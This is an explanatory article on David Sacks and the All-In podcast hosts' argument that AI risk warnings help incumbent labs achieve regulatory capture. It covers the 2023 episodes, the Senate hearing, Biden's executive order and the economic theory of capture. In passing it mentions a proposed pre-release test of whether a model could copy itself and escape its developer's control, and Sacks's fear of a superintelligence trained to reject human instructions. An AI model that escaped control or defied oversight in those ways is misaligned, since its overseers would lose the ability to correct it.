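# David Sacks, the All-In podcast and the claim that AI risk warnings protect incumbents

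## Who are David Sacks and the All-In hosts, and what do they claim about AI risk?

The technology investors Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg host All-In, a weekly American podcast about business, technology and politics. In 2023 and 2024 Sacks, joined to varying degrees by his co-hosts, argued on the show that warnings about dangerous AI benefit the companies that issue them. According to this argument, a frightened public will accept strict rules that only the largest AI companies can afford to follow. Sacks brought the argument into government after Donald Trump named him White House AI and crypto czar in December 2024.

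Economists call the outcome the hosts describe regulatory capture, which is regulation made or run for the benefit of the regulated firms instead of the public. It usually benefits incumbents, the firms already established in a market, at the expense of firms trying to enter it. The hosts call many of the people who warn about AI "doomers", a mostly hostile label for people who think advanced AI may cause a catastrophe such as human extinction.

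### The podcast and its hosts

The four hosts were poker friends who launched the show in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Calacanis moderates as they discuss the week's news, argue, and tease each other about money. The directory Podfriend carries the show's tagline, "Industry veterans, degenerate gamblers & besties", and recommends it to people who want the industry's conversation "including the biases and bravado". AI is one subject among many. According to the show's own summary, an episode from early October 2025 covered the buyout of the games company EA, short-video apps, and a new model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and ended with a debate about state and federal regulation.

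The hosts make their claims about AI in loose conversation, often in reply to a joke or an interruption, which matters for anyone who wants to hold them to their words. Each host speaks only for himself. Calacanis told the author Tim Ferriss in 2022 that the four have "four different directions they want to take it".

The best available audience figure is about 750,000 downloads and YouTube views per episode, counted by the market research firm Podscribe. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Podcast Is Now Hot in Washington Too* (Sayre and Simonetti, 2025), a Wall Street Journal story, reported that figure and placed the show among the top 100 podcasts in the United States. The figure may count someone twice if they download an episode and also watch part of it. It also dates from July 2025, when Sacks was already in the White House, so it is a poor guide to how many people heard the 2023 episodes.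 Who listens may matter more than the size of the audience. By 2025 cabinet secretaries and senators were regular guests, and the show's annual summit in 2024 had drawn about 1,950 people at $7,500 a ticket.

Sacks was born in Cape Town in 1972, grew up in Tennessee, and studied economics at Stanford and law at Chicago. He joined the start-up behind PayPal in 1999 and became its chief operating officer. (Axios' *Trump names Musk ally David Sacks "AI & crypto czar"* describes him as a co-founder of PayPal, but Sayre and Simonetti call him chief operating officer, which fits the rest of the record better.) eBay bought PayPal for $1.5 billion in 2002. Sacks then co-founded Yammer, a workplace messaging service, and sold it to Microsoft for $1.2 billion in 2012. In 2016 he spent ten months as interim head of Zenefits, a personnel-software company in trouble with insurance regulators, and negotiated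 a nationwide settlement with them. Late in 2017 he co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young companies in the hope that a few grow very large.

Palihapitiya was a Facebook executive before he founded the investment firm Social Capital in 2011, and he invested early in Sacks's company Yammer. Calacanis sold a network of blogs to AOL, was an early investor in Uber and the trading app Robinhood, and advised Elon Musk on the purchase of Twitter. Friedberg, who once worked at Google, founded the Climate Corporation, a farm-data company that Monsanto bought for about $1.1 billion, and now runs the agricultural technology company Ohalo. In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Basu (2026) describes Calacanis as the political outlier, who often criticizes Trump on Iran and inflation but otherwise shares his co-hosts' view of AI as revolutionary.

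All four hosts earn much of their living by investing in new companies, some of which build or use AI. They know firsthand how compliance costs affect a ten-person firm, and they stand to lose money if their companies face such costs.

### Spring 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By the following February, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users, and OpenAI was selling a $20 monthly subscription. In March it released a stronger model, GPT-4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Until that winter, few people outside the industry had heard of any dispute about whether such models might be dangerous.

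Two documents brought the dispute to a general audience. The first was an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Musk.

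The pause letter doesn't fit the hosts' argument well. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it, and OpenAI, as the leader, had the most to lose, because a six-month halt at the level of GPT-4 would have let its competitors catch up. Musk's motives are easier to suspect, since he signed the letter in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. But he was entering the market, so any commercial motive he had was the opposite of an incumbent's.

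The second document fits the claim much better. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of the three labs signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Two weeks earlier Altman had told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models.

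The chief executives were warning that their technology might kill everyone while selling it and raising money to build more of it, which could strike any listener as odd. There are several possible explanations. An executive may believe that somebody will build the technology anyway and that a careful company should get there first. He may have found that describing the product as dangerously powerful makes it sound impressive. Or he may want rules that his own company can meet and a start-up cannot, which is the explanation Sacks came to favour.

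The statement alone is not enough to decide between them. It contained no proposed rules, so nobody could directly gain a protected market from it, and many of its signatories had no product to protect. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, had left Google that month, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. The observation about selling and warning applies to the executives who signed, but not to the professors.

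The pattern has continued, though. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes Amodei as the head of a $183 billion company who has centred its brand on safety and transparency. A warning about AI from such a company also serves as advertising.

### Three theses

What the hosts say about AI risk usually comes out as one accusation. It contains three, and they call for different evidence.

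- The capture thesis: frontier labs ask for rules that keep their rivals out.
- The donor thesis: a small group of wealthy donors finances the alarm about AI.
- The exaggeration thesis: the harms that people fear from AI are much less likely, or much further off, than the warnings suggest.

Sacks has put the capture thesis most bluntly about Anthropic. In October 2025 he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) repeats the quotation, but the article is admiring and partisan, and is useful mainly for its dated quotations. The thesis is easiest to test when it concerns the threshold at which a rule applies. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote on 17 October 2026 that a bill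 circulating in Congress, which he said Anthropic had written, would treat every model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model. He argued that this threshold would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley.

OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a South Korean opinion piece that supports Sacks, estimates that training current frontier models takes about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. A bill aimed only at the leading companies could therefore set a much higher threshold and still cover them. Sacks also worried about companies that don't train models on that scale themselves. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. If a start-up took an open-weight model that was above the threshold and trained it further for its own customers, Sacks thought it would "presumably"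 inherit all the duties of a frontier lab, though he was guessing at how the bill would work. He also allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, a milder position than his charge of fear-mongering.

Sacks tends to conflate other complaints about regulation with complaints about regulatory capture. In August 2026 he attacked a proposed body that would test models before release as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Both men are talking about delay, but testing would delay Anthropic's models along with everyone else's. It would help Anthropic only if waiting hurt small companies more than large ones, which may well be true but needs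 evidence.

The donor thesis concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or per hour, and whose donors fund much of the work on AI safety. The hosts claim that what looks like a broad body of concerned experts is largely a network paid by the same few donors. They made a recent version of this claim in September 2026, after warnings by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had drawn wide attention in Washington. Basu reports that the hosts spent much of their next episode portraying the backlash as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Basu attributes this to the hosts as a group, so it can't be assigned to any one of them. Saying that a campaign is orchestrated goes further than saying who funds it. Grant records can show who paid an organisation, but different evidence is needed to show that the funder decided what its staff, or a researcher who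 had just resigned, would say in public.

Sacks's argument that AI risks are exaggerated is more careful than his reputation suggests. In a May 2025 episode, he told Calacanis that mass job loss and a superintelligence beyond human control were both "legitimate things to worry about". He objected that people were hyping these worries "to a level that there's simply no evidence for", and accused Amodei of picking the most sensational version each time. His tone was sharper by September 2026, when he told reporters for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic."

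In August 2025, Sacks predicted that AI would develop as a division of labour, with general models as a base and many start-ups building specialised products on top, and that no single superintelligence would capture all the value (Fortune, 2025). In his view, the spread of openly available models would keep any one company from dominating the technology. If competition among many models keeps AI safe, then a rule that reduces the number of competitors makes the world more dangerous, whatever its purpose. The weakness of this argument is that competition spreads power among companies but does little to prevent harms that any one model could help cause, such as the making of a biological weapon.

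Job losses, biological weapons and loss of control are also separate questions, and someone can be right to dismiss one and wrong to dismiss another. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Friedberg saying at a Washington event in July 2025 that AI is "not destroying jobs", but that has no bearing on the other two. Sacks does not dismiss loss of control altogether. In a clip that circulated on 1 December 2026, he said his biggest worry was a frontier company that trains a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, and he called that a recipe for Frankenstein. He had Anthropic in mind, but many of the people he calls doomers would recognise the fear. The "no evidence" remark from May 2025 was about the models of that month. A year later, Basu writes, Anthropic's Mythos model worried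 the White House enough for it to consider government oversight before release.

Each of the three theses can be true while the others are false. A lab's leaders may sincerely fear a catastrophe and still prefer the version of a safety law that hurts their rivals. Noah (2026) takes roughly this position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, where he calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The fears may also be overblown even if the people who hold them are honest and have no market to protect. And the advocates may be right even if a handful of donors pay for most of the advocacy.

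The hosts often move from one thesis to another without saying so. In the May 2025 episode, Sacks claimed that Anthropic's warnings went beyond the evidence, then immediately asked why and answered that there was "an agenda here". Exaggeration is some reason to look for a motive, but it does not show which one, since people also overstate dangers because they are frightened or want to be heard. The capture thesis holds that companies are behind the alarm, while the donor thesis holds that philanthropists are. The two fit together only if the philanthropists' money goes to rules that the companies want. When donors pay for a bill and the labs lobby against it, evidence for the donor thesis counts against the capture thesis.

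The claim that AI's dangers are exaggerated matters most for policy. A rule that shields incumbents simply harms everyone else if the dangers are small, but it might be justified if they are large. In that case, the sensible response to regulatory capture would be to rewrite the rule.

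## What did the hosts say in 2023 about AI companies that asked to be regulated?

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. Three days later, All-In released an episode about it, "Sam Altman plays chess with regulators". The hosts returned to the subject in another episode in early November, after President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI. The two episodes contain most of the argument that Sacks later took to Washington, along with a good deal of disagreement among the hosts.

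### Altman's testimony and the May episode

The witnesses at the hearing were Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked them to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman said he would create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities. He also wanted safety standards, including tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Finally, he wanted audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, quotes that part of the exchange.

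Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules himself, and Altman replied, "I love my current job." People outside All-In shared the suspicion. WNYC Studios replayed the exchange on the radio programme *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, where the journalist Will Oremus said that no company had done more than OpenAI to push this form of AI. The presenter, Brooke Gladstone, wondered about Altman's motives.

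Sacks said, "Sam just went straight for the end game here, which is regulatory capture," according to All-In Podcast Summary's *E129* (2023), a third-party digest that names its speakers but gives only a line or so from each. The episode's show notes (All-In Podcast, 2023) list about 37 minutes on AI, including a chapter headed "Regulatory capture angle".

The licence fits the accusation best of Altman's three ideas, because an agency that refuses a licence keeps a rival out altogether. But Altman left open the scale at which a licence would be required, which would decide who got hurt. A licence that applied only above GPT-4's level would have bound OpenAI before almost anyone else, while a much lower cut-off would have caught start-ups and universities. Mollman (2023) reports in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* that Altman told the senators he did not want to slow down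 small start-ups or open-source projects, then added, "We still need them to comply with things."

According to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, IBM's Montgomery argued instead for "precision regulation", which would oversee the use of AI in high-stakes areas such as hiring, criminal justice and medicine. IBM was well behind OpenAI in large language models and had little to gain from a licence to build them. The incumbents that testified disagreed about what the rules should be, though a cynic could say that each asked for the ones that suited it.

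In the May episode, Friedberg made a practical objection, saying that AI models were becoming smaller and more widespread, which made them harder to regulate. According to Summify's *E129*, a machine-made summary that doesn't say who was speaking, one of the hosts compared regulating open-source models to auditing every upgrade of Linux, the free operating system that anyone may copy and alter. The hosts also discussed a model that the start-up MosaicML had published that month and said cost about $200,000 to train. If a useful model costs that little and runs on a personal device, a licensing agency would have to police thousands of developers, many of them abroad.

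This seems to conflict with what Sacks said, because a licence can't protect OpenAI from open models if nobody can regulate them. Both claims can be true if the licence can be enforced against businesses but not hobbyists. A regulator can stop an American start-up from selling a service built on an open model, because the start-up has an address and customers, even while the model itself goes on circulating. Friedberg's point is also weaker for the most expensive models. Altman had said in April that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and only a handful of companies could spend that much. Whether licensing those companies would have been futile depended on how soon cheap models would catch up.

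Palihapitiya favoured thoughtful oversight, according to the same digest. He thought it was new for Silicon Valley to be "more circumspect about a technology than Wall Street". The digest gives no position for Calacanis.

Altman did not stick to the proposal. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported that in May 2025, with Republicans in charge of the Senate, he told another committee that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous". By July 2026 he was proposing certification again, this time through an international forum led by the United States, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described critics who again feared regulatory capture. Giving up the licence in 2025 would be odd if he had wanted it chiefly to shut out rivals, although he may have judged that the new Congress would never agree to it.

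### Bill Gurley's talk

Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist at Benchmark whose investments included Uber and Zillow, spoke at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles in September 2023. He called his talk "2,851 Miles", after the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington, and had the audience shout, "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" Sacks had been using the term "regulatory capture" since at least May, so he did not get it from Gurley. Gurley added the slogan, the joke about distance and cases from other industries.

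One of his examples was Tropos Networks, a company his firm, Benchmark, had backed. Its equipment could cover a city centre in Wi-Fi, and hundreds of mayors were interested. Verizon and Comcast then used lobbyists to push bills through the Pennsylvania legislature that protected the two companies from city Wi-Fi. According to TubeGraph, a machine-made summary of the session, more than 22 states eventually outlawed municipal broadband. Those laws were clearly not safety rules, which limits how far the example applies to AI.

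Gurley's example of medical records comes closer. Under a 2009 law, the federal government paid doctors to adopt electronic records if the software had features that a federal office specified. Judith Faulkner, the head of Epic Systems, the largest supplier, was the only corporate representative on the government's health technology council. Gurley speculated that the office had based its list of features on Epic's product. A start-up that wanted to begin with a simple, cheap product could not enter the market.

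Gurley added that the Justice Department had won record fines from Epic's smaller competitors because they lacked the required features. His account understates what the competitors were accused of. In the best-known case, which eClinicalWorks settled for $155 million in 2017, the department alleged that the company had cheated to get its software certified. Still, a compulsory list of features can stop a market from changing, regardless of who wrote it. Safety tests for AI would mostly list things a model must not do, so they are less likely to match one company's product, but a company that helped design the tests would have a head start.

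Gurley's weakest example is the Telecommunications Act of 1996. He pointed out that the four largest companies' share of the market rose from 48% to 85% within about five years of its passage. But Congress wrote the law largely to remove barriers between telephone and cable businesses, and companies merged once the barriers were gone, so the example is better evidence of the risks of loosening rules than of making them.

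When he turned to AI, Gurley showed a headline about Altman's testimony and accused the incumbents of spreading "a negative open-source message". He thought they did it "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". He was guessing at their motive, but Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had come close to supporting him. In an interview that March, quoted by Mollman, Sutskever explained why OpenAI no longer published its models. He expected open release to become dangerous, but conceded that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Gurley's accusation goes further, because Sutskever was explaining why OpenAI kept its own work closed, not asking for rules against anyone else's.

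Gurley closed by crediting Silicon Valley's success to its distance from Washington, and the audience applauded loudly. That November, the entrepreneur Steve Blank objected in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong* (2023) that this was poor advice for start-ups entering a regulated market, because they can't escape the rules by ignoring the people who write them.

### The November episode

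Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023. Calacanis was away when the other three hosts discussed it a few days later, in All-In Podcast's *E152*. The automatic transcript doesn't name the speakers, but the hosts address each other often enough to show who made the main points. For example, one host hands over to Sacks just before the remark about "pre-crime", and another later credits him with it.

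Sacks said AI "has been convicted of a pre crime". The term comes from Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, in which the police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. Sacks meant that the order began with a "parade of horribles" and gave officials the job of guiding the technology away from them before any had happened. He cited a blog post by Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, about books on his shelves from the 1970s and 1980s in which people predicted that computers would cause mass unemployment and end privacy. No president responded with an order to guide the microprocessor, and Sinofsky thought that if one had, IBM would gladly have helped to write the rules.

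Congress did respond to one of those fears. The Privacy Act of 1974 limited what federal agencies could do with people's records, but it did not restrict how companies built computers. In other industries, governments act before harm occurs. The AI Now Institute quotes a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, which notes that licences are common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Sacks's analogy therefore works only if AI is more like the personal computer than the airliner, which people who take the warnings seriously will not accept.

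Sacks then discussed who had shaped the order. The press had reported that Biden grew more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain. Sacks suspected that officials were spreading the story because "they don't want to admit how the EO really happened". He said lobbyists and powerful people from the big technology companies had come in, all "clamoring for regulatory capture" so that they could define the rules and keep out new entrants. He described open-source software as a main target, and said the first priority for a closed company such as OpenAI was to "pull up the ladder" while open-source projects were still weak.

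He named no meeting and cited no clause that a lobbyist had written. Palihapitiya came closer to giving first-hand evidence. He had met Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and Schumer's staff, and he thought that anybody with access to the drafters had been able to add something to the order. But the White House wrote the order, not Schumer. Palihapitiya's meetings also show that investors in start-ups, as well as the heads of the labs, had access to politicians in 2023.

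The events of that summer are better evidence for Sacks. In July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their models and would develop watermarks for AI-generated content. The order covered both subjects, so the leading companies were already familiar with its contents. Meta, however, had just released the open-weight model Llama 2 and was hardly trying to keep competitors out. Because of this, one of the hosts thanked God for Mark Zuckerberg. The hosts also noted that Llama 2's licence required any company with more than 700 million users to ask Meta for permission, and one of them preferred the models of the French start-up Mistral.

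Finally, Sacks predicted that the order would lead to a "federal software commission". The order told many agencies to write their own rules or standards, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology on testing, the Commerce Department on labels, and the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission on their respective subjects. Sacks counted 29 parts of government on a new council to coordinate them. He expected that as the requirements piled up, companies would "cry uncle" and beg for a single agency to deal with. Because every technology company was adding AI to its products, he argued, that agency would end up governing all software, and two people in a garage would need permission from Washington to start a company. Sacks credited Gurley with the point about distance, though he remembered the distance as 2,200 miles.

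TubeGraph credits Gurley with warning at the summit that an agency modelled on the Atomic Energy Commission would turn software into the next "Big Pharma". But the passage comes from the conversation on stage after his talk, so one of the hosts may have said it.

In the ladder story, large companies want the rules and help write them, while in the commission story, politicians overload the companies with paperwork until they give in. A large company could profit either way, since it can hire the lawyers, but evidence for one story doesn't support the other. The timing is a problem for the commission story. Sacks cited Altman as an example of the industry asking for a single regulator, but Altman had asked in May, five months before the order directed any agency to write anything.

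When a co-host asked whether the order was confusing on purpose, so that the industry would give in, Sacks said, "I don't know if it's that conscious." He attributed this to politicians who believe in central planning, or who perhaps see a way to get campaign contributions. Friedberg had remarked that a new president could easily overturn the order, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, before the prediction could be properly tested.

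### Outcomes and methods

Friedberg was at least as hostile to the order as Sacks, but mainly for reasons other than regulatory capture. He called the fear of AI destroying the world "largely fear porn" and objected that governments were trying to regulate "systems and methods" when they should regulate "outcomes and applications". His example was fraud. A law against using software to impersonate someone describes a harm, and a court can decide whether the defendant did it, whereas a rule about the size of a model doesn't describe a harm. He also argued that the field was moving too fast for such rules. The research paper behind today's language models dated only from 2017, and he said the order would look like "medieval literature" in three years.

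He was just as scornful about watermarks. People had been altering photographs with Photoshop for thirty years, Pixar made whole films on computers, and singers corrected their voices with software. He asked what share of a picture's pixels a machine would have to generate before the picture counted as AI.

This is a better argument than the one about lobbyists, because a rule about methods can be bad whatever the motives of the people who wrote it. It is also close to what IBM had asked for in May, so an incumbent can favour regulating outcomes too. Its weakness is that courts deal with fraud after the fact, by punishing the offender and compensating the victim, and neither is much use after a catastrophe. Friedberg said, correctly, that there is no crime until someone commits one, but governments also regulate dangerous things such as explosives before anyone is harmed.

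### What the order required

Friedberg and Palihapitiya both described a rule that required developers to report to the government if their model exceeded a certain number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. The order instead based the reporting requirement on the number of computing operations used for training. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, until the Commerce Department defined something better. Parameters did appear in the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which Friedberg read out and which included "at least tens of billions of parameters" as one of several conditions.

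The difference matters for the claim about open source. The largest version of Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters, so a rule that began at tens of billions would have caught it. Meta trained it on about two trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter and each token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³

That is less than a hundredth of the order's threshold. Even Llama 3.1, the largest open-weight model Meta released the following summer, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under half the threshold. The companies closest to the threshold, including OpenAI and Google, had the most money for training. The threshold was also ten times the one Sacks would attack in the 2026 bill.

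Developers above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The administration used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make these reports compulsory, so Friedberg understated the requirement when he said the order "largely demands voluntary action". He also exaggerated the government's access when he said that officials would be able to enter private servers and run audits, because the order gave nobody a right of entry. It did not include the licensing that Altman had asked for in May, or any power to block a release.

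The order directed the Commerce Department to study watermarking methods and write guidance, and it provided for labels on the government's own content. It did not require film studios or musicians to label anything. It also called for a consultation and a report on the risks and benefits of open-weight models. Sacks could reasonably worry about where that would lead, but the department's report, published in July 2024, advised against restricting such models for the time being.

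The hosts' criticism of the order's sprawl was better founded. The order ran to about 110 pages, involved many agencies and left them to work out much of the substance. Friedberg was also right that a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. The most advanced models now take about 10²⁷ operations to train, ten times the order's threshold, and cheaper models will exceed it too. The order allowed for this by telling the Commerce Department to update the threshold regularly.

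### Palihapitiya's case for an FDA for AI

Palihapitiya had been calling for regulation since the spring. He opened the 14 April issue of his newsletter, *What I read this week* (Palihapitiya, 2023), with "Regulating AI" and a link to a report on Schumer's plans for a law. Around the beginning of May he joined a panel on the need for AI regulation for subscribers of The Information, a technology news site. In the November episode he mentioned a blog post in which he had asked for regulation, probably his opinion piece for The Information, "The Case for Big Action to Regulate Artificial Intelligence". In that piece he called regulation "a necessary and proven boundary condition of capitalism" and argued that expert oversight had helped economies to grow, even when it came late or worked badly at first.

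His model was the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews the evidence for a new drug before the maker may sell it. He said in November that most AI was just software and needed no special treatment. But he thought developers in a few specific kinds of business should have to put a product in a sandbox, a closed setting where others could examine and test it, before selling it. He thought those businesses would be easy to identify, but he didn't name them.

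Palihapitiya's proposal differed from Altman's, under which the need for a licence would have depended on the scale of a model's capabilities. Palihapitiya wanted to examine products for particular uses, which puts him nearer to IBM and, in part, to Friedberg. His plan would still have required approval in advance, which Sacks called pre-crime. Marcus had also recommended a review like the FDA's at the Senate hearing. Palihapitiya, as an investor in young companies, had reason to dislike the cost of such a review. Neither he nor Marcus ran a frontier lab, so the demand for tests before release did not come only from companies that stood to gain from them.

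He criticized Biden's order as "a little bit of a kitchen sink" with arbitrary requirements. Borrowing Sacks's phrase, he said companies would be guilty in advance without knowing whether they had broken a rule. How far his view had changed since the spring depends on one word in the automatic transcript. He recalled that his post had listed the arguments against his own proposal, and the transcript continues, "unfortunately, I have to say every single one of those arguments is not valid". "Unfortunately" makes little sense there, and he may well have said "now valid", which would concede that the order had borne out every objection. Either way, he went straight on to defend the sandbox. In the same conversation, Sacks held up the FDA and the drug industry it oversees as a warning of what would happen to software.

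## How could safety rules protect the companies they regulate?

Sacks held up drug regulation as a warning. Economists often cite it as a case in which rules make people safer and also favour large companies. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established manufacturer can afford this more easily than a small one. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman sees the same pattern in the American banking reforms of 2010. Congress wanted safer banks, and the cost of the new rules led many small banks to leave the business.

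A rule can protect incumbents without anyone wanting it to, but the hosts make the stronger claim that AI companies want the rules because of the protection. Most of the economics behind both ideas comes from three works published in 1971 and 1983.

### Why a company might want to be regulated

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. People now associate the idea of "regulatory capture" with him, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in the article.

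Stigler argued that an industry with political influence would seek rules instead of money because money attracts newcomers. If the government had paid oil refiners a subsidy, every new refinery would have claimed a share. The refiners obtained quotas on imported oil instead. The quotas cost American buyers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler thought half that amount in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry.

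Stigler expected any industry with enough influence to try to control who could enter its market. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938. The licensing system Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023 would have given an agency the same kind of power over AI. Stigler also expected companies to seek rules against substitutes for their products, as butter producers did with margarine. For a lab that sells access to a closed model, the obvious substitute is an open-weight model.

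Stigler's most detailed example is the limits on truck weight that every American state had by the early 1930s. Trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for a truck that served only one railway station and so did not compete with the trains, but only 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more. Damage to the roads can't explain that difference. Across all the states, however, Stigler found that limits were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where the railways made long hauls and had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were good. Good roads are a sensible public reason to allow heavier trucks, so even in this example both private pressure and a real public concern shaped the rules.

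A safety rule costs the incumbent money too, but the incumbent can still gain if the rule raises its rivals' costs. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) imagined a market with one dominant company and many small rivals. If the rivals' costs rise, they produce less, and the dominant company can charge more or sell more. It gains even if no rival closes, and without the initial losses of a price war. One example they gave was a compulsory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

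They also worked out when the strategy pays. If the dominant company keeps its output the same, it comes out ahead when

Δp > ΔAC

Here Δp is the increase in the price it can charge because its rivals are weaker, and ΔAC is the increase in its own average cost. Suppose a rule adds 10 cents to a lab's cost of serving a customer and lets it charge 60 cents more. The lab gains 50 cents per customer, even though it can truthfully say that the rule raises its costs. But if customers can easily switch to something else, the price hardly rises and the lab loses money.

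Early work on raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs, which grow with each unit sold, according to Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals' fixed costs*. A written safety plan is closer to a fixed cost, since a company pays for it once however many customers it has. A fixed cost gives surviving rivals no reason to produce less, so it helps the dominant company mainly by forcing some rivals to close and discouraging others from starting. Salop and Scheffman's model allows for this effect.

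Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such a rule can win political support. In 1976 Yandle joined a government council, where he reviewed proposed regulations and hoped to make them cheaper. To his surprise, some industry representatives feared he would get rid of costly rules. He compared the situation to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because customers had nowhere else to buy alcohol that day. The two groups did not have to meet, and the Baptists could be entirely sincere.

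In the May 2025 All-In Podcast episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, Calacanis described AI safety in similar but less kind terms. He suggested that people with money at stake were using "useful idiots" and people with "god complexes" to become one of three winners, whereas Yandle's theory doesn't require one group to use another.

The comparison between labs and bootleggers is imperfect, because a bootlegger ignores the Sunday law and pays nothing for it, while a lab has to obey the safety rule it supports. Whether the lab still gains overall depends on Salop and Scheffman's condition. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude".

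### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $2 million a year for a written plan, outside auditors and lawyers. That would be 20% of spending for a start-up that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.2% for a lab that spends $1 billion.

Now suppose lawmakers exempt every developer that spends less than $100 million a year.

| Invented company | Yearly spending | Share spent on the rule, no exemption | Share spent on the rule, with exemption |
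|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $10 million | 20% | 0% |
| Mid-sized developer | $150 million | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Frontier lab | $1 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The start-up now pays nothing, while the lab still pays. The mid-sized developer bears the heaviest burden and is also the company most likely to challenge the lab soon, although 1.3% is unlikely to stop it. A start-up that grows past $100 million takes on the whole $2 million at once. If lawmakers never raise the cut-off, the rule will cover more companies as spending on AI increases.

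Stigler's work gives some reason to expect exemptions like this one, because he thought small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. When the government limited oil imports, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8%. In an August 2026 post on X, reported by Kahn, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier labs and help their smaller competitors, often with exemptions based on revenue or training costs. Anyone can check such a claim against the text of a bill, such as California's SB 1047, which set its main cut-off at $100 million in training costs.

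An exempt start-up may still suffer if it builds on a large open-weight model whose developer has to follow the rule. If that developer passed on its $2 million compliance cost to 1,000 start-ups, each would pay $2,000, or 0.02% of its spending. But if the developer stopped publishing its models, the start-up would have to buy access to a closed one, perhaps from the frontier lab. An extra $500,000 a year would be 5% of its spending. The cost of the paperwork matters much less to the start-up than whether the developer keeps publishing. The developer might well stop if the law made it responsible for what other people did with a model it could not recall.

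Lawmakers could also treat a start-up as a frontier developer once it modified a large model, as Sacks feared the 2026 federal bill would. The start-up would then lose its exemption and pay the full 20%.

### The argument, premise by premise

The hosts never set out their argument formally, but it needs something like these steps:

1. Much of the cost of a safety rule is fixed, so it weighs more heavily on small companies than on large ones.
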